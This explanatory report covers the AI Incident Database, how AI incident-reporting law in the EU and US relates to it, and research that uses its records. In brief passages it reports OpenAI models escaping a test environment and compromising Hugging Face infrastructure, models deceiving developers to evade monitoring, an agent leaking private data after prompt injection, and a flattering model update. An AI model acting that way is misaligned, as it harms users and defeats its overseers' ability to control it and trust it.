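The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers much the same four kinds of harm as the OECD's definition, but harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. In its draft guidance, the Commission interprets the clause on rights as covering only significant, large-scale interference, so a single mistaken £90 fine like the one in Bath would not qualify even in the EU.

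The Commission published the draft in September 2025, after the Act's 2 August deadline for the final version. It wrote that reporting under the Act "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible", and quoted the OECD's definitions. The OECD had itself used the proposed Act when it wrote those definitions. The Commission's use of the OECD framework links the AIID indirectly to European law.

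The two reporting forms still differ considerably. As *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* explains, the Commission's draft form identifies the product by its serial number, software version and entry in an EU database. The OECD's criteria cover how people were using the system and how much autonomy it had. The Commission also defers a firm answer on causes to the final report, whereas the OECD's criteria include categories of cause from the start.

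The Commission's draft test for causation is whether the harm would have occurred without the incident or malfunction. The AIID's editors apply much the same test, but the similarity is probably accidental, since courts used the test long before either of them.

It is also unclear whether Article 73 binds anyone yet. Its starting date is 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but in June 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the AI Omnibus, that postponed other rules on high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and policing, and from August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. They include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 may have little practical effect until they apply. The final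 guidance had still not appeared when the Forum wrote its timeline, after the amendment was published on 24 July.

The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

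California's SB 53 is narrower still in most respects. It covers death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), death or injury from a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Its fourth category doesn't require harm. It covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The AIID would probably not count such a case as an incident unless it came close to hurting someone. The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

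These definitions have little in common with the AIID's, and McGregor does not claim to have influenced them. He mentions SB 53 only as an example of a law limited to the most serious cases.

H.R. 9333, the U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), was introduced on 18 June 2026 and is much closer to the AIID in scope. According to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 9333*, the bill's definition of a "flaw" includes vulnerabilities, incidents, accidents and misuse, even where nobody intended harm. NIST would develop common definitions and a national database with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. According to PolicySoup's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, NIST could also modify an existing database. That database could in principle be the AIID, but it could equally be a government list of software flaws, so the provision is not evidence of a link between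 the bill and the AIID.

A week later Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced H.R. 9477, which would make reporting compulsory. It covers cases such as a model trying to evade human oversight, and would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours. PolicySoup lists H.R. 9333 as still in committee. Both bills will lapse if they don't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

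### Why companies and governments share so little

McGregor meant the AIID to be one collection among others. He expected companies and governments to record incidents themselves and share them, and he chose the name "Responsible AI Collaborative" with that in mind. In June 2026 he conceded that this "has not materialized in the way we hoped", and he gave different explanations for companies and governments.

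McGregor blames legal liability for companies' reluctance to record incidents. People who sue over a defective product must show that it harmed them, and their lawyers can demand written records of that harm through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. McGregor points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with about two thousand other lawsuits awaiting the result. The engineers who best understand a failure therefore work for a company with good reason not to write it down. Many companies keep bug reports and user complaints, which McGregor calls "incident analogues", but avoid describing them as harms.

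This is plausible, though McGregor cites no company that gave liability as its reason for not reporting. Embarrassment alone might deter companies, and until recently few laws required anyone to report. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident suggests that a company will sometimes report a serious failure despite the legal risk, at least when a regulator may be entitled to know about it.

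McGregor thinks the obstacle for governments is political. They have collected data on software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies mostly accept this because it helps them defend their own systems. A government list of harms from AI products would help people sue powerful companies. Software has never faced scrutiny like that of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which publishes data on dangerous products. McGregor notes that the commission's power to do so is still contested.

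He recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. He is working with the organisation Arcadia Impact on how to do this. In his view, governments should start with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and broaden the collection once they have the staff and systems for it. He likes H.R. 9333 because it starts with definitions and voluntary reports but leaves room for safety incidents later.

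The advice to companies would probably make individual products safer, but it gives up much of the AIID's original purpose. If a company's lawyers keep the details of a translation error confidential, a risk officer at another company still cannot find them. Confidentiality could also make it harder for injured people to learn what went wrong.

Starting with security has a similar drawback. No attacker was involved in the Bath fine or the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, so a government that collected only security incidents would record neither. It would record them only at the later stage, when it began collecting evidence of harm that people could use in court. McGregor expects political resistance to be strongest at that stage.

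## Research that uses the database's records

Anyone can download the AIID's full records, so researchers can study AI incidents without waiting for companies or governments to share their own. But the records come mostly from the press, which may limit how much researchers can learn from them.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found that most AIID records had only core details, such as a title, a date and the system involved, and no taxonomy labels. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to fill in the rest. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 AIID incidents.

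Simon Mylius developed the tool while a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. As Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the tool gives the reports on each incident to a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which summarises them, lists the harms and picks the risk categories. The tool then asks the model in a second request to rate how severe each harm was. This request includes only the list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings. The tool also stores a short reason for every decision, so people can trace mistakes.

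Each incident receives five classifications:

- Harm severity, with a separate rating for each kind of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss or loss of privacy.
- EU risk level, which is unacceptable, high, limited or minimal under the AI Act's criteria.
- Cause, meaning whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release.
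- Domain, one of seven broad areas of risk, such as discrimination or malicious use.
- Subdomain, one of 24 narrower categories, such as "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation".

The last three come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks from earlier publications. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* traces the causal categories to work by Roman Yampolskiy, whose list of failures was also a source for the AIID's first collection. According to the paper, it is still unclear how well categories designed for possible risks fit incidents that have already happened.

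The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents from 2021 to 2025, as did deliberate harms, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell. It also reports that systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents.

That last trend doesn't mean AI systems became more reliable. If such failures stayed at 50 a year while scams rose from 50 to 150, the failures' share would drop from a half to a quarter. The AIID's editors can also shift the shares by searching harder for one type of incident, as Atherton did with the press in Kosovo.

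The 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine both used these results, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

### How well the models classify incidents

Mylius's early spot checks suggested that about a fifth of incidents had a severity rating that differed from a human's by one or two points. The June 2026 update describes a more systematic but very small test.

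The MIT team chose ten incidents, one from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified them separately, following the same instructions as the models and using only the AIID's reports. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a final answer for each label. The team compared those answers with the ones given by Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time, and by seven possible replacements.

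For categories without a natural order, such as domain, the team counted how often two raters made the same choice. Severity and EU risk level do have an order, so for these it also used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily. The penalty is the square of the distance between two ratings, so a 1 against a 4 costs nine times as much as a 1 against a 2. The formula then compares the total penalty with the total that chance would produce:

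weighted kappa = 1 − (actual penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives a score of 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. A negative score means the raters agreed less than they would have by chance.

The two reviewers' agreement scored 0.31 on harm severity and 0.56 on EU risk level. For severity, the total penalty for their disagreements was 69 percent of what would be expected by chance. These scores are conventionally called "fair" and "moderate", so the task is evidently hard for people too.

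Several models matched or beat the reviewers' level of agreement on severity, domain and cause at the first attempt. The better models fell just short on subdomain. The models did much worse on EU risk level, where four of the eight scored below zero: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B.

The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations for their EU ratings and propose clearer instructions. The team tested the five proposals separately and then together. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every classification. When the team ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 was also the most consistent, averaging 94 percent, compared with 69 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

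This evidence is encouraging but weak. The team measured the improvement on the same ten incidents it had used to revise the instructions, so the gain may not carry over to others. With ten incidents, one changed answer also moves an exact-match score by ten percentage points. The team plans to hold back a separate set of incidents for later checks.

The comparison probably also overstates how well the models do relative to people. The human baseline is how well two reviewers agreed before they talked, but each model is scored against the answers they settled on afterwards. Either reviewer would probably have scored above the baseline against those answers, because they helped choose them.

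Mengesha and colleagues ran a similar check, in which people and a language model decided which incidents matched a research question. For injuries and damage from self-driving cars, agreement between the model and the people averaged a kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.56 among the people. For chatbots and self-harm, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. This test was also small, with three people rating the first topic and four rating the second.

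The tracker's main trends mostly use the labels that did better in the pilot. The rise in intentional harm is based on the cause labels, on which every model did better than the reviewers. The rise in fraud is slightly less certain because it depends on the subdomain labels. Both trends are safer to use than a ranking of incidents by severity, since even the two reviewers agreed only modestly on severity.

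### Matching new reports to old incidents

The AIID's editors decide by hand whether a new report belongs to an existing incident. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), Russo, Orlando and colleagues used those past decisions to train software that suggests a match. They worked from an October 2024 copy of the database with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports.

The software has to match reports of the same incident even when their details differ. In Incident 2, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. According to one headline, 54 workers received treatment, while according to another, 24 went to hospital. The software converts the title and text of each report and incident into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then ranks the existing incidents by how close their numbers are to those of the new report.

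In a test on 475 reports, the software included the right incident in its top three suggestions 98.2 percent of the time, compared with 58.4 percent for a standard keyword search. When the software was given only titles, its score fell to 77.2 percent. In a separate experiment, Russo and colleagues increased the training data from 571 reports to 2,855. The top-three score rose from 92.1 to 95.3 percent, with a dip to 88.3 percent in between.

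Real editing would be harder than the test, in which every report belonged to an incident already on the list. Editors also receive reports of new incidents and have to notice when none of the suggestions is right. In addition, editors had probably written some of the incident descriptions from the same reports that the software had to match. Russo and colleagues have not yet tried the software in the AIID's daily work, where it would be most useful for giving editors a shortlist.

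### Who responds after an AI harm

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) accept that the AIID has fallen short of its original aim. They agree that press reports rarely contain enough technical detail for engineers to learn how to avoid a failure. They think the records are better suited to studying how people and institutions react when AI causes harm.

Researchers downloaded the database in March 2025, when it had 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They labelled each incident by who suffered the harm and by whether anyone knew who had built and used the system. They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had tagged at least one report as a "response".

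This AIID tag was meant for public statements from those responsible, in the hope that they would explain what went wrong. Only 5 of the 163 tagged reports were statements of that kind. One was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Another came from the company behind a security robot that hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. In the statements, the companies promised to learn from the incidents but didn't explain what they had learned or would change. The other 158 reports contained indirect comments, such as remarks to journalists, often blaming someone else, or reactions from people who had no part in causing the harm.

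Incidents were more likely to have a tagged response when nobody knew the system's developer or user than when one organisation had both built and used it, even though the responsible company is easier to identify in the second case. Single-organisation incidents made up 45 percent of the database but only 33 percent of the cases with a response. Incidents with no known developer or user made up 9 percent of the database and 29 percent of the cases with a response, and most of these involved deepfakes. After reports that fake nude images of pupils had circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, the AIID's records covered the reactions of parents, the school, the police and members of Congress, two of whom reintroduced a bill against such images.

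When the attacker was anonymous, the tagged reports mostly record other people demanding action because nobody responsible had come forward. The percentages are therefore not evidence that victims of anonymous attackers get better redress. Also, 29 percent of 48 is only about 14 incidents, and the tags depend on which articles contributors happened to submit.

Richards and colleagues also tentatively suggest that companies respond more fully when they harm another organisation than when they harm ordinary users. Microsoft opened an inquiry after one incident that harmed an organisation, but after Tay it only published the blog post. The difference between these two cases could have many other explanations.

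### Growth in use and growth in harm

None of these projects can measure how often AI causes harm, because the AIID doesn't record how much people use each system. Suppose a database has 100 incidents involving translation software one year and 200 the next. If people used the software one million times in the first year and four million times in the second, the rate fell from 100 to 50 incidents per million uses. If use grew only to 1.5 million, the rate rose to about 133.

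Changes in press coverage also complicate the comparison. If the press covered half of the incidents in the first year and all of them in the second, there were actually 200 incidents each year. With four million uses in the second year, the true rate would have fallen from 200 to 50 per million.

Mengesha and colleagues, who include McGregor, therefore estimate harm and use separately. They first specify who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm and the period covered. Matching incidents in the databases give a minimum for the harm, and surveys, official statistics or company figures help estimate the rest. When use is growing, they call the trend "escalating" if harm per use is also growing and "mitigating" if it is falling. Two other labels cover shrinking use. They give no label when the evidence is too thin, and their software does not infer a trend from a database that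 has fewer than three matching incidents in either period.

Self-driving cars are a relatively easy case because US regulators require companies to report certain crashes. The counts of 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025 come from those reports, not from the AIID. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. They rate the trend "mitigating", even though the number of incidents nearly doubled.

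Even here, the researchers had to estimate part of the mileage by extrapolating from an industry association's totals and from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator. In a May 2026 draft, they estimated that mileage had only doubled, which made the fall in the rate less than 10 percent, compared with about 42 percent in the later version.

Their study of chatbots and self-harm had an even weaker basis. Nobody had counted how many Americans use chatbots for emotional support, so in the May draft they instead used survey answers about using ChatGPT for learning or entertainment. This produced estimates of 64 million people in 2024 and 88 million in 2025, and a rating of "escalating". That rating deserves little confidence without usage figures from the companies.

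### What press reports leave out

An incident reaches the AIID only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI was involved and makes it public, and a contributor then finds the story. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a shocking chatbot reply to an American user easily meets these conditions. Harm from a credit-scoring system that marks down people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country could be missed at any stage, because each victim sees only a refused loan.

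Contributors' interests also affect what the database contains. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, and warned that this number might reflect the choices of a small team of editors. One prolific contributor told them about searching for articles on an incident until new ones stopped being interesting or time ran out.

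Finding the cause of an incident usually takes information that the press never sees. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an agent that reads malicious text on a web page and sends a user's private information to a stranger. The developer may have filtered the agent's inputs badly, the agent may have had access to sites it should not have, or it may have misunderstood its task. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs records of the agent's actions and reasoning, and details of its tools.

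Sometimes even the developer is unsure what caused a problem. After an April 2025 update made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering, the company could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, might together have caused the flattery.

In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) accept that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an incident. They argue that experts can still infer likely causes, because a system's purpose is nearly always public and its technology often is. This is reasonable as long as readers treat the inferred causes as hypotheses that someone with better access could test.

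Mengesha and colleagues add that a steady bias distorts trends less than totals. If the press covers one incident in ten every year, a doubling in reported incidents still reflects a doubling in real ones. They concede that coverage is often less steady, since a viral story can change what journalists look for.

Researchers can also use the records to identify a kind of failure, though not to measure how common it is. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, several of them into emergency vehicles. The count doesn't show whether Teslas crash more often than other cars, but repeated collisions with parked fire engines and police cars are reason enough for engineers and regulators to test whether the software has trouble detecting these vehicles.

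Such closer study can reveal a lot when the evidence exists. Richards and colleagues cite Carl Macrae's 2022 analysis of the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the way the company was organised. He could draw on published official investigations, which most incidents in the AIID never receive.
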